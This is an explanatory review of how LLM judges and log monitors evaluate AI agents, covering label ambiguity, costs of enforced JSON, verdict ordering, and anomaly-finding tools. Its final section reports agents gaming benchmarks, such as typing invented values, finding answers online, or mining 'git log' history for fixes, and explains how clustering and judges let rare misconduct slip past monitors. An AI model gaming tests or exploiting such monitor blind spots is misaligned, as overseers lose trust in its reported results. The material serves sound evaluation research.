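Collecting more forced-choice labels would measure the 38% more precisely but wouldn't show which combination of views produced it. If the 40% of people who accept both labels were replaced by 8% who accept only "toxic" and 32% who accept only "not toxic", the forced-choice results would stay the same. Knowing the 20% tie-breaking rate wouldn't make it possible to tell the two groups apart from these results. The share of people who accept "toxic" could be anything from 38%, if nobody accepts both labels, to 100%, if 77.5% accept both and the rest accept only "toxic".

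There are more unknowns than equations. With k labels, there are 2^k − 1 possible non-empty response sets (31 for five labels), but forced choice yields only one number per label. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover θ from O only if every possible response set contains a single label, and they call such a task fully specified. Otherwise, infinitely many values of θ fit the same labels.

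An extra label can make a task fully specified. If the form offers "maybe" and defines it as "both labels are reasonable", raters in the example would answer 30% "toxic", 30% "not toxic" and 40% "maybe", which are the values in θ. This works only if raters follow the definition. If they also choose "maybe" for comments they don't understand, the "maybe" share will mix two kinds of case, much as AgentRx's "Inconclusive" label does.

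The full version of the model adds a matrix for mistakes, such as overlooking a label that the rater would accept on reflection. These mistakes explained most of the annotators' disagreements in the ordering-agent study. A low agreement score can't by itself show whether raters made mistakes, held different views or broke ties differently.

### How the wrong judge gets chosen

Developers often compare several judges and choose the one whose forced-choice labels best match people's. In the table below, Judge A is the judge from the example, and Judge B never considers both labels reasonable.

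| | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts both | Says "toxic" under forced choice | Accepts "toxic" in a response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 38% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 62% | 70% |
| Judge B | 38% | 62% | 0% | 38% | 38% |

Judge B scores better under forced choice because its labels match people's perfectly. But if the website wants to remove comments for which at least half of people would accept the label "toxic", only Judge A leads to the right decision.

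Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing response sets instead. Their measure squares the difference between the share of people who accept a label and the share of the judge's runs that accept it, then adds up the squares for all the labels. Judge A gets a perfect score of 0, and Judge B gets 0.32² + 0.08², or about 0.109. The same calculation on forced-choice labels gives 0.115 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B.

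### What the experiments measured

Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. One task concerned toxicity, and the others covered properties such as whether a summary is fluent, whether an article supports a sentence, and whether one statement follows from another. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rankings matter less now than the reasons for them.

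Each judge answered both prompts 10 times per item. To compare how judges break ties, the researchers estimated how often a judge that gave the negative label under forced choice would also accept the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges. In the toxicity example, the figure is 0.52 for people, because 62 of every 100 say "not toxic" and 32 of those 62 would also accept "toxic". The figure for Judge A is 0.21. A gap as large as the example's is therefore realistic, at least between judges.

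Judges selected by forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. Performance in the study means how well a judge's labels serve a later use, either content filtering or prevalence estimation. For content filtering, it is how often the judge and people would make the same decision to allow or suppress an item. For prevalence estimation, it is how closely the judge's estimate of a property's frequency matches the estimate from people's response sets.

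The 31% is probably a difference in percentage points, because Guerdan and colleagues describe a rise of 0.28 in error, on a scale from 0 to 1, as an increase of 28%. That rise came from choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge fluency. It scored best on a common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. On one of the tasks about whether one statement follows from another, however, the standard approach did pick the best judge for the later use.

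The datasets contain only people's forced-choice labels, so the researchers didn't know which other labels those people would have accepted. They assumed a tie-breaking rate for people and repeated the analysis across the range they had estimated for the judges. The 31% therefore shows how much damage forced choice could do if people break ties in certain plausible ways. The finding that judges differ from one another is firmer because it doesn't depend on that assumption, although asking for everything that "could reasonably apply" may itself lead some models to add labels.

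The toxicity task also overstates how common ambiguity is, because the researchers deliberately picked comments on which human raters had disagreed.

For developers who already have forced-choice labels, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both forced-choice and response-set answers for a small sample and using them to estimate how people break ties. With about 100 such pairs, this method selected judges almost as good as those chosen with complete response sets. The test was easy, though, because the constructed human data used a single tie-breaking rate for all items in a task, as the method assumes. Real raters may call a borderline insult toxic but a borderline joke non-toxic.

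### A policy that nobody wrote down

Judge A resolves 80% of ties as "toxic", which amounts to a policy on borderline comments that nobody at the website chose. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the general problem "ambiguity collapse": a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the ways in which people normally discuss and contest its meaning.

People often settle ambiguous terms too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ, partly because a single model may apply its reading to a vast number of cases. Users are also more likely to treat a model's confident answer as final, and they usually have no named author or formal procedure to appeal to. If ten moderators rated the comment in the example, they would probably disagree, and someone might ask why. If the website keeps only the judge's most frequent label, every comment like this one is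 recorded as "toxic", with no trace of the disagreement.

One harm they describe is the "loss of residuals", in which borderline or anomalous cases get a definite label that hides how hard they were to classify. Researchers who sort texts into themes, for example, sometimes put awkward passages under a temporary "miscellaneous" heading for later review. Those passages can show that the themes need revising, but if a model labels the texts in advance, the researchers may never notice them. The effect can also spread when developers use a model's labels as the correct answers in a new benchmark, because other systems then lose points for interpreting the term differently.

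Gur-Arieh and colleagues support their conceptual argument with examples but don't measure how often such harm occurs. They also accept that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful. A website, for example, has to either keep a comment or remove it.

With response sets, a person still has to make that decision, but can make it openly by choosing a rule. In the example, 70% of people accept "toxic" and 70% accept "not toxic". A children's site might remove any comment that at least half of people would accept as toxic, while a political forum might keep any comment that at least half would accept as not toxic. The children's site would then remove this comment and the forum would keep it, and each could cite its rule as the reason.

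### When none of the labels fits

Letting a judge select every label that fits doesn't help when no label fits. One of the 11 tasks gives the beginning and end of a story and asks which of two explanations could connect them. In the prompt's example, Jenny leaves a window slightly open and comes home to a messy house. The first explanation is that a thief got in through the window, and the second is that her husband came home and closed it. If the first were that Jenny had bought a coat, neither would account for the mess. But the response-set prompt allows only A, B or both, and tells the judge not to explain its answer, so the judge would have no valid way to reject both explanations.

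The mathematical model also leaves out the possibility that no option fits. Guerdan and colleagues count 31 response sets for a five-point scale, every combination except the empty one. Their null category is for invalid replies, and their agreement measures penalise a judge for using it. A judge that answered "none" would be scored like one that made a typing error. A developer who chose judges by these scores would therefore be less likely to choose one that objects to the options.

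The human toxicity data have a similar gap, because "no" and "unsure" share a category. A person who couldn't make sense of a comment may count as having called it not toxic.

Multiple labels can even make an anomaly harder to spot. For example, if the real cause of a failed run is missing from CocoaBench's list, a judge can assign two or three labels that partly fit, making the run look fully explained.

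Allowing an empty response set would fix part of this. In the earlier example, a judge that was 90% sure "something else happened" had to report 60% success and 40% failure. If it could leave the set empty, about 6% of its runs would accept "success" and 4% would accept "ordinary failure". These shares don't have to add up to 100%, so the low total shows that the judge nearly always rejected the whole list.

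The judge would have to leave the answer blank, but many models in the missing-answer tests chose a wrong option even when the prompt let them decline. Even with a blank, the developer would know only that something unexpected had happened in the video, not whether the robot had dropped a towel or hit someone.

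## Enforced JSON: what the format itself costs

Even when a form has every label a judge needs, the judge can still misreport an episode if filling in the form makes it reason worse. For example, a judge might work out in plain prose that a customer's allergy rules out an order, but miss the conflict when it has to answer in JSON. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether this happens. Most of their evidence comes from maths, logic and science questions, because software can check the answers.

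### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON or XML. Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software.

One disputed task was to join the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. In the original results, a small Llama model scored about 70% in free text and under 10% in JSON. Kurt found that the JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. With a prompt that showed the fields and an example, the same model scored 73% when asked for JSON and 77% when software enforced the format.

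Kurt's company had a stake in the answer, but the objection is sound because a comparison of formats is worth little if the prompts differ this much. Kurt also pointed out that Tam and colleagues' own results were better with enforced formats on some classification tasks, which matters here because most grading is classification.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured separately how much performance models lose when the prompt asks for a format and when constrained decoding enforces it. They gave ten models competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and compared free text with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The formats shown in the paper have only two fields, reasoning followed by the answer. If a model broke the format, they still tried to extract its answer, so a missing bracket didn't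 automatically count as a mistake in reasoning.

The six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered an average of 61.5% of questions correctly in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Most of the drop therefore came from asking for the format. Enforcement raised the share of valid answers from 56% to 92% but didn't improve accuracy.

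This may be partly because the models did less work. In 71% of comparisons, the formatted answer was shorter than the free-text answer to the same question. Models were most likely to lose a correct answer where the format changed the length of their output the most.

Recent closed models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained between 1.2 and 2.5 percentage points on average when the prompt asked for a format, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. But when software forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer maths questions in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which are valid XML but don't answer the question. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training had prepared it only for enforced JSON.

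Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran a similar comparison on 200 grade-school maths problems and found that enforcement was the expensive step:

| Model | Free text | Asked for JSON | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

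Asking for JSON helped two of the three models. Verma considers the gpt-oss result noisy, but the drop for Llama is too large to dismiss.

The two studies even found opposite effects on the same model. Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points on maths when Lee and colleagues asked it for JSON, and gained 4.2 when Verma did. The difference in problems may explain this. Competition maths takes more working than grade-school maths, so a format that shortens the working should lower scores more.

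Verma's first attempt at this comparison went wrong because Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, was still on. In free text, the model kept reaching the length limit before it gave an answer, so it scored only 27.2% on problems where it normally gets about 92%. Taken at face value, the result would have suggested that JSON made the model far better at maths.

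### Small models and valid mistakes

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal device. When the prompt asked for JSON, the models answered 19.7% of 3,000 problems correctly. When software enforced a schema with only an answer field, they answered 11.0% correctly. The share of answers in valid JSON rose from 61.5% to 100%, but the share that were valid JSON and wrong also rose, from 49.5% to 88.9%.

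However, many of the right answers in the first condition were in broken JSON. If we count only right answers that software could use, the two conditions are almost equal, at 12.0% and 11.0%. They differed most in how easy the failures were to detect. A program can detect broken JSON and ask again, but it can't tell a wrong answer in valid JSON from a right one.

In a second test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Its JSON was valid every time, with or without enforcement, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when software enforced the schema. In one case the user asked for a 30-minute meeting, and the model got everything right except the length, which it gave as 180 minutes.

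The errors are oddly uniform, which weakens what looks like strong evidence that enforcement harms reasoning. All 104 wrong entries had the wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error. If the model had become worse at understanding requests, we would expect more wrong dates, times and names as well. The cause may instead be how the model and the decoding software handled that one number.

Enforcement also helped one of Ray's models, SmolLM2, which was poor at producing the format by itself. The size of the effect depended on which decoding software Ray used, so a result may not carry over to another system even with the same model and schema.

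### Room to work

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a format does harm when it competes with the task for a model's limited capacity. Fan gave GPT-4o-mini 100 hard maths problems and varied what it had to return:

| Required output | Correct | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 60% | 752 |
| Any valid JSON (the provider's "JSON mode") | 51% | 436 |
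| A detailed JSON schema, described in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| A forced function call | 10% | 328 |

A forced function call requires the model to reply with the inputs for a piece of software. In practice, the models wrote only those inputs, which left no space to work through the problem. The drop from 60% to 51% could be chance, but the other two drops are far too large for that.

The detailed schema had fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. To find out whether the longer instructions caused the loss, Fan asked for the same things in ordinary prose. GPT-4o-mini averaged 62.3% over three runs with the short free-text prompt, 53.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 34.3% with the detailed schema. So the longer instructions lowered the score by 8.6 points, and requiring JSON lowered it by another 19.4.

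Claude Haiku 4.5 fell even further with this schema, from 88.7% to 52.5%, although Lee and colleagues had found no loss for the same model. Most of the difference comes from a length limit. Fan's schema made Haiku write so much that 49% of its answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84.0%. Haiku did slightly better than in free text when given a light schema with one reasoning field and one answer field, much like the formats in *The Format Tax*. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it barely helped, so its loss has some other cause.

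Stronger models did better, though perhaps not perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.7% with the detailed schema and 89.3% in free text. But when Fan later repeated one of the tests with that schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%, while its results in other formats held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's side. Whatever the cause, it would affect a developer who relies on such a model for grading. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, but that is a difference of seven problems out of 133 and could be chance.

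Fan found, as did Lee and colleagues, that models recover most of the loss if they reason in free text first and then put the answer into the format. For GPT-4o-mini, this closed 87% of the gap between free text and the detailed schema. In Lee and colleagues' tests on open-weight models, using a second call to reformat a free-text answer significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Letting the model think privately before it wrote the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11.

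Adding a reasoning field to the schema can also greatly improve accuracy. GPT-4o got 17% of Fan's problems right with only an answer field, 59% with both fields, and 56% in free text.

### Verdict first or reasons first

If a schema has fields for both reasons and a verdict, their order matters. A program reading the JSON can ignore the order, but a language model writes from start to finish, and each token can depend only on what came before it. Let x be the episode with its instructions, r the reasons and v the verdict. A judge that writes its reasons first produces its answer with probability

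$$p(r \mid x)\; p(v \mid x, r)$$

while a judge that writes its verdict first produces it with probability

$$p(v \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, v)$$

In the second expression, the verdict doesn't depend on r. A judge might write "success" for a towel-folding video and then mention in its reasons that the towel ended up on the floor, when it can no longer change the verdict. A model that thinks before writing any of the fields can avoid this if it notices the towel while thinking.

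This shows that a verdict written first cannot use the reasons written after it, but not that those reasons would have improved it. Direct tests with judges give mixed results.

A judge's score can change depending on whether it gives the score or its reasons first. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), GPT-4 rated 25 sets of dialogues with flaws such as repetition and contradiction. Its average score was 5.34 when it gave reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, although the reasons were similar. The difference doesn't show which order was more accurate.

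Some evidence favours having judges give their reasons before the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that did this with judges that gave only a verdict. It checked whether the answer a judge preferred in a direct comparison was also the one it scored higher separately. Most judges were less consistent without explanations. On the harder questions, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while the strongest stayed about the same or improved.

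Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 maths and coding prompts. When Yorke asked for the verdict alone, without reasons, the outcome changed on 41.6% of prompts, and ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Some of the change is ordinary variation, since rerunning the original version changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. The verdict-only prompt also dropped instructions to work out an answer and look for errors, so the change can't be attributed to the missing reasons alone. Still, the judge may be calling more ties because it misses differences it would have found by working through the answers.

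The verdict-only judge was also much more repeatable. Its outcome changed on only 5.6% of prompts in a second run. A developer who tested only for repeatability would therefore prefer the judge that does less checking.

Other evidence favours giving the verdict first. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a judge rated short texts from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed better with people's when it gave the score before the explanation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested all three arrangements on answers to medical and scientific questions. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether each answer met a given criterion, and the researchers compared their verdicts with a majority vote of three stronger models. Giving the verdict before a critique was the most accurate arrangement in five of eight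 settings. It also did best in 12 of 16 comparisons when the researchers used the verdicts to train other models. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it to a wrong verdict.

However, judges that gave the verdict first were more lenient than those that wrote the critique first, a difference that accuracy doesn't show. They recognised more of the criteria that an answer met, but fewer of those it failed to meet. That may be a good tradeoff when most answers are sound and the aim is to train a model, but it's a bad one when the aim is to catch a rare failure.

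The kind of judgement probably matters as well. A judge may need little more than a first impression to rate a short text, but it has to connect several events to see that an agent placed an order despite an allergy. The second task is more like a maths problem, so the argument for writing reasons first is stronger there. However, none of these tests used long episodes with rare faults.

### How much a judge is likely to lose

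Model size explains only part of the variation. Haiku did well with a light schema but failed with a heavy one, mostly because it reached the length limit. GPT-4o did well with a reasoning field, but its performance dropped sharply without one. Developers can change both the schema and the length limit without changing the model.

The effect of a format also depends on the task. On Fan's grade-school maths problems, no format made a significant difference for any of the four models. On graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the detailed schema raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points in law and lowered it by 13 in physics. Fan suggests that going through the options one by one helps in law, while physics needs a continuous chain of steps. Checking an episode against a list of criteria may be more like the law questions, in which case a well-designed form could help a judge.

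*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on turning customers' requests into orders, a task closer to the ordering agent's. Enforcing a JSON schema instead of only asking for one changed the share of orders with the correct meaning from 83.0% to 81.3% for the strongest model and from 31.7% to 36.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both changes could be due to chance. Enforcement also reduced Llama's rate of accepting unsafe orders from 13.3% to 8.3%, but at that rate its orders still need another check before they reach the kitchen.

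So a capable recent model with a short schema and space to reason will probably lose little accuracy on ordinary episodes. A small model with a long schema, or any model that must give its verdict without reasoning first, may lose a lot.

### Limits on form and limits on answers

Most of these studies treat "JSON" as a single condition, although a schema can do two things. It can require a field called "answer" that may hold any text, or it can also restrict what that field may contain, for example to a closed set of labels. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) call the first a format constraint and the second a validity constraint, and measure them separately.

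They used the last-letters task again. Their format constraint accepted any text as the answer, while their validity constraint accepted only four letters. In one arrangement, the models reasoned in free text and then gave the answer in JSON. These are some of the results:

| Model | Nothing enforced | Form enforced | Form and four letters enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
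| Gemma-2-9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Enforcing the format barely helped these models, because they already followed it. Limiting the answer to four letters raised scores by up to 17.4 points. In one example, a model correctly listed the last letters of four names as a, a, d and y, but then wrote "aaday", which the limit changed to "aady". Some of the gain comes from tidying, such as removing spaces between letters, but in cases like this one the limit corrects an answer that didn't match the model's reasoning.

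Scoring explains some of the other gains. When Gemma-2-9B had to reason inside the JSON, enforcing the format raised its score on grade-school maths from 0% to 86.7%. Without enforcement, only 0.2% of its answers were in the required format, and the study counted the rest as wrong. Llama-3-8B rose from 42.1% to 71.8% in the same test, but Verma found that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B lost 25.3 points on the same kind of problem. Any measured effect of JSON therefore applies only to one combination of model, prompt, schema, software and scoring rule.

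Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, constrained decoding cannot make the right answer less likely. Suppose that the prompt and the reasoning R stay the same, and let y* be the right answer. Let Z be the product, over every step towards y*, of the feasible mass (the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens). The probability of the right answer under the constraint is then

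$$p_C(y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{p(y^* \mid x, R)}{Z}, \qquad 0 < Z \le 1$$

Dividing the right answer's probability by Z can't reduce it, because Z is at most one. The more wrong answers the constraint rules out along the way, the smaller Z becomes and the more that probability rises. This is why the four-letter limit helped more than the format alone.

The proof assumes that the constraint permits the right answer, y*. Nguyen and colleagues state this assumption, and it held in their tests because four names always have four last letters. With an anomaly, the constraint excludes the right answer, so its probability falls to zero however sure the judge was.

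### Why a closed list can score well and still hide anomalies

A closed list can raise a judge's score on a test made up mostly of ordinary episodes, for the same reason that the four-letter limit worked. Suppose a judge gives the right label a probability of 0.80 on ordinary episodes, other permitted labels 0.10, and answers outside the list 0.10. Blocking the outside answers raises the right label's probability to 0.80 / 0.90, or about 0.89. If the judge gives "something else happened" a probability of 0.90 on anomalies, the closed list reduces that probability to zero.

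If 1% of the test episodes are anomalies, the judge's average probability of giving the right answer is

$$0.99 \times 0.80 + 0.01 \times 0.90 = 0.801$$

without the list, and

$$0.99 \times 0.889 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.880$$

with it. The closed list improves the average by about eight points and removes every report of an anomaly. By this measure it would remain the better choice until anomalies made up about 9% of the episodes.

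Nearly all the accuracy tests use questions whose answers fit the schema, such as maths problems where the answer is a number and the schema has a field for it. These tests can show that a format makes a model skip its working or run out of space, but not what happens when no field can hold the right answer.

A small experiment by Nguyen and colleagues comes closer. They asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the software blocked both words and permitted only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Enforcing the original labels had changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but enforcing the substitutes lowered it by between 5.6 and 9.2 points. A model that would otherwise answer correctly can thus choose wrongly when it has to use another word. This happened even though every review still had several correct substitutes, whereas none of the eight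 stage names describes a dropped towel.

In some of Verma's function-calling tests, none of the available functions suits the user's request, so the model should call nothing. Llama-3.1-8B correctly held back in 79.0% of these cases and Mistral-7B in only 46.0%. A developer couldn't have predicted this gap from the models' results on ordinary requests, where their accuracy was 55.5% and 54.5% and both always produced valid JSON. But Verma gives only one rate of holding back for each model, so the test doesn't show whether enforcing a schema makes a model more or less likely to hold back.

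## Monitoring that reads records without a fixed list of faults

Most of the forms described so far require someone to guess what might go wrong before the judge reads anything. Developers can instead have a model read the records first and take the categories from what it finds. Some researchers still choose a few broad questions in advance, then look for surprises in the answers.

### Reading the logs behind a leaderboard

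Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks over 21,730 attempts, at a cost of about $40,000. They then searched 2,184 logs from four of the benchmarks, about a tenth of the total, with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find behaviour a user describes.

They chose six subjects in advance: breaking instructions, misusing tools, recovering from mistakes, checking results, meeting obstacles in the environment, and cheating. For each benchmark, they wrote a simple question on each subject and refined it in Docent, usually into a full decision tree. GPT-5, acting as the judge, then applied the questions to every log. A log could receive several flags or none, so the judge never had to pick a cause.

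The search found behaviour that the scores did not show. In SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, an agent that had to calculate a grid of physical quantities returned a grid of zeros. In CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, an agent that ran into errors typed invented values into the code. Airline agents made expensive mistakes, such as charging $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. A benchmark that scores only success gives an agent that makes such a mistake the same score, zero, as one that declines to book.

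Some of the surprises weren't the agents' fault. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, 56% of failed attempts met an obstacle such as a crashing browser. In the airline benchmark, the official agent's file of worked examples contained real test questions. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending $1,000 on the tests, and threw out the scores. All their printed examples of unsafe bookings come from this agent. The bookings still happened, but they don't show how often a sound agent would make such mistakes.

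The paper's most quoted finding is also milder in the logs than in the abstract, which describes agents "searching for the benchmark on HuggingFace instead of solving a task". The analysis found eight cases of agents coming across a correct answer online, and the paper prints three. One agent reached the dataset by googling the question and kept looking elsewhere, another planned to verify the answer it had found, and the third decided not to use the answer it found.

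The six questions also limited what the search could find. The one about cheating was broad enough to catch tricks nobody had listed, but others were narrow. For CORE-Bench, "instruction following" meant only that the final file used the right field names and data types. An agent could have emailed a stranger during the task without being flagged under any of the six questions. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) therefore classes Docent as a tool for investigators who already have a behaviour in mind.

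For three of their questions, none of them about cheating, Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of 31 to 49 flagged logs and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They didn't measure recall, because finding missed cases would have meant reading long logs that the judge hadn't flagged.

### Describe first, then group

Anthropic's Clio system starts without a list of faults. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, built it to study how people use the company's chatbot, and they credit earlier tools that summarise and group other kinds of text. Applied to robot videos or agent logs, the procedure has four steps:

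1. A model describes each episode in a sentence or two, such as "The robot dropped the folded towel beside the box, then picked it up."
2. Software converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups descriptions whose embeddings are close together.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. People look through the groups and open some of the original episodes in any that seem odd.

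Clio also arranges its groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones. In ordinary usage studies, privacy rules keep analysts from reading the conversations, and Clio deletes groups that contain too few people. Anthropic drops the minimum group size for safety investigations, in which a small number of authorised staff can read the original conversations.

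This approach can reveal things that no judge could report from a single episode. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke a rule, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic banned. Clio also helped find gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

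Clio costs $48.81 to run on 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each, though agents' logs are usually much longer than chats. It put 94% of 19,476 synthetic test conversations into the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can recover common topics, but the test didn't measure whether a single strange conversation would stand out.

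*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) applies the same idea to failures by teams of AI agents. GPT-4o-mini described what went wrong in 700 failed attempts, using a prompt that named no types of failure. Software sorted the descriptions into 16 groups, and GPT-4o-mini named each group under a rule that banned vague words such as "communicate" and "verify". The researchers chose 16 groups because that was the smallest number at which each group came mainly from one family of puzzles. This choice may have separated the failures by type of puzzle instead of type of error, so the same error on different puzzles could easily end up in different groups.

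### How a rare event disappears into a group

Clio groups descriptions with k-means, a standard method that looks for the k groups with the smallest value of

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where x_i is the embedding of description i, C_j is a group and μ_j is the average embedding in that group. The sum is small when every description lies close to its group's average.

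Suppose a group contains 1,000 descriptions of towel folding, half about slow folding and half about untidy folding, and the average of each half lies a distance a from the average of the whole group. If k-means could form one more group, separating the halves would reduce the sum of squared distances by 1,000a². Separating a single description of a robot hitting someone, at a distance D from the group's average, would reduce the sum by only about D². Separating the strange event would therefore be the better choice only if D were more than about 32 times a (32 is roughly the square root of 1,000).

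K-means also has a full-coverage rule, since it puts every description into some group. The description of the injury would probably end up under a title such as "Robot folds towels slowly". Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. More groups would help, but people would have more to read.

Zhong and colleagues' tool, Hodoscope, looks for behaviour that is more common in one set of runs than in others, even if it is rare overall. It splits runs into single actions, has a model summarise each one, and places the summaries on a two-dimensional map. For each model g out of K, it then calculates

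$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{g' \neq g} f_{g'}(p)$$

where f_g(p) is the density of that model's actions around point p on the map. A high value means that the model does something there that the others seldom do, and a person reads examples to decide whether it matters.

In one test, a coding agent used the command "git log" to look through a project's stored history, which let it find the correct fix. Only 79 of its 4,006 actions used the command, but they formed a visible cluster. Claude Opus 4.6 judged such an action to be "a routine investigation step" until it received a report of the exploit. An escape option wouldn't have helped, because the judge considered the action routine.

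Hodoscope also exposed a previously unreported flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code: the original code was still in the project's history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so there were probably 16 tasks, which would mean each of those four models solved only two fewer. Their drops could be due to chance, but MiniMax's larger drop is harder to explain that way.

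Across three datasets, a reviewer who read actions in Hodoscope's suggested order would reach a confirmed exploit after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. These counts assume that the reviewer has already picked the right model or set of tasks to examine. The method also depends on the sets differing, so if every model used an exploit equally often, Δ would be close to zero and the map would show nothing unusual.

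### What a summary leaves out

Hodoscope's summaries leave out task-specific details so that two agents doing the same thing in different projects appear close together. Without summaries, a reviewer would have to review about 31 actions instead of 3 to find the exploit in the "git log" case.

However, a summary may leave out the detail that made an action wrong. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that some behaviour is anomalous only given the task's purpose or safety requirements. "The agent placed the customer's order" describes thousands of ordinary conversations as well as the one in which the customer had just mentioned a dairy allergy. If the summary omits the allergy, the grouping software cannot separate that conversation from the rest. Hodoscope at least links each point on the map to the original action, but a reviewer needs a reason to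 open the link.

### A detector trained on three kinds of anomaly

Judging each run separately also keeps rare events from disappearing into large groups. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to classify an agent's log as normal or anomalous and give the number of the first bad step. The agent can then go back to before that step and try again.

They defined three types of anomaly in advance. In a task failure, the agent reasons wrongly or takes a wrong action. In an inefficient process, it completes the task with unnecessary steps. In an unwarranted continuation, it keeps going when the task is impossible or already finished.

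To make training data, Liu and colleagues took successful runs from an existing collection, inserted a fault of one of the three types into each, and had a language model write what happened next. The dataset contains both the faulty runs and their originals, 63,484 runs in all. The team used most of these to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and kept a tenth for testing.

| Model | Detection score (macro-F1) | Bad step correctly identified |
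|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without this training | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| TrajAD | 81.8% | 53.8% |

The detection score averages the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs. To get credit for finding a bad step, a model also had to produce text that roughly matched the actual error.

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on an unfamiliar kind of task. They trained a version without any runs from embodied AI, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated world, and tested it on those runs. It scored 83.1% on detection, close to the 83.8% for a model trained on all the tasks, but it identified the bad step in only 38.3% of cases, compared with 52.5% for the other model.

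TrajAD never held out a type of anomaly from training, so its results don't show whether the model would notice a type beyond the three it was trained on. The output format would allow the model to report one, since "anomaly" can cover anything and the model doesn't have to name a type. Training on two of the types and testing on the third would be one way to find out.

The definitions also fit some misconduct badly. Liu and colleagues call a successful run inefficient if a shorter one could achieve the same outcome. An agent that copies the answer from a benchmark's dataset may finish in very few steps, so this definition can classify a longer, honest search as the anomaly.

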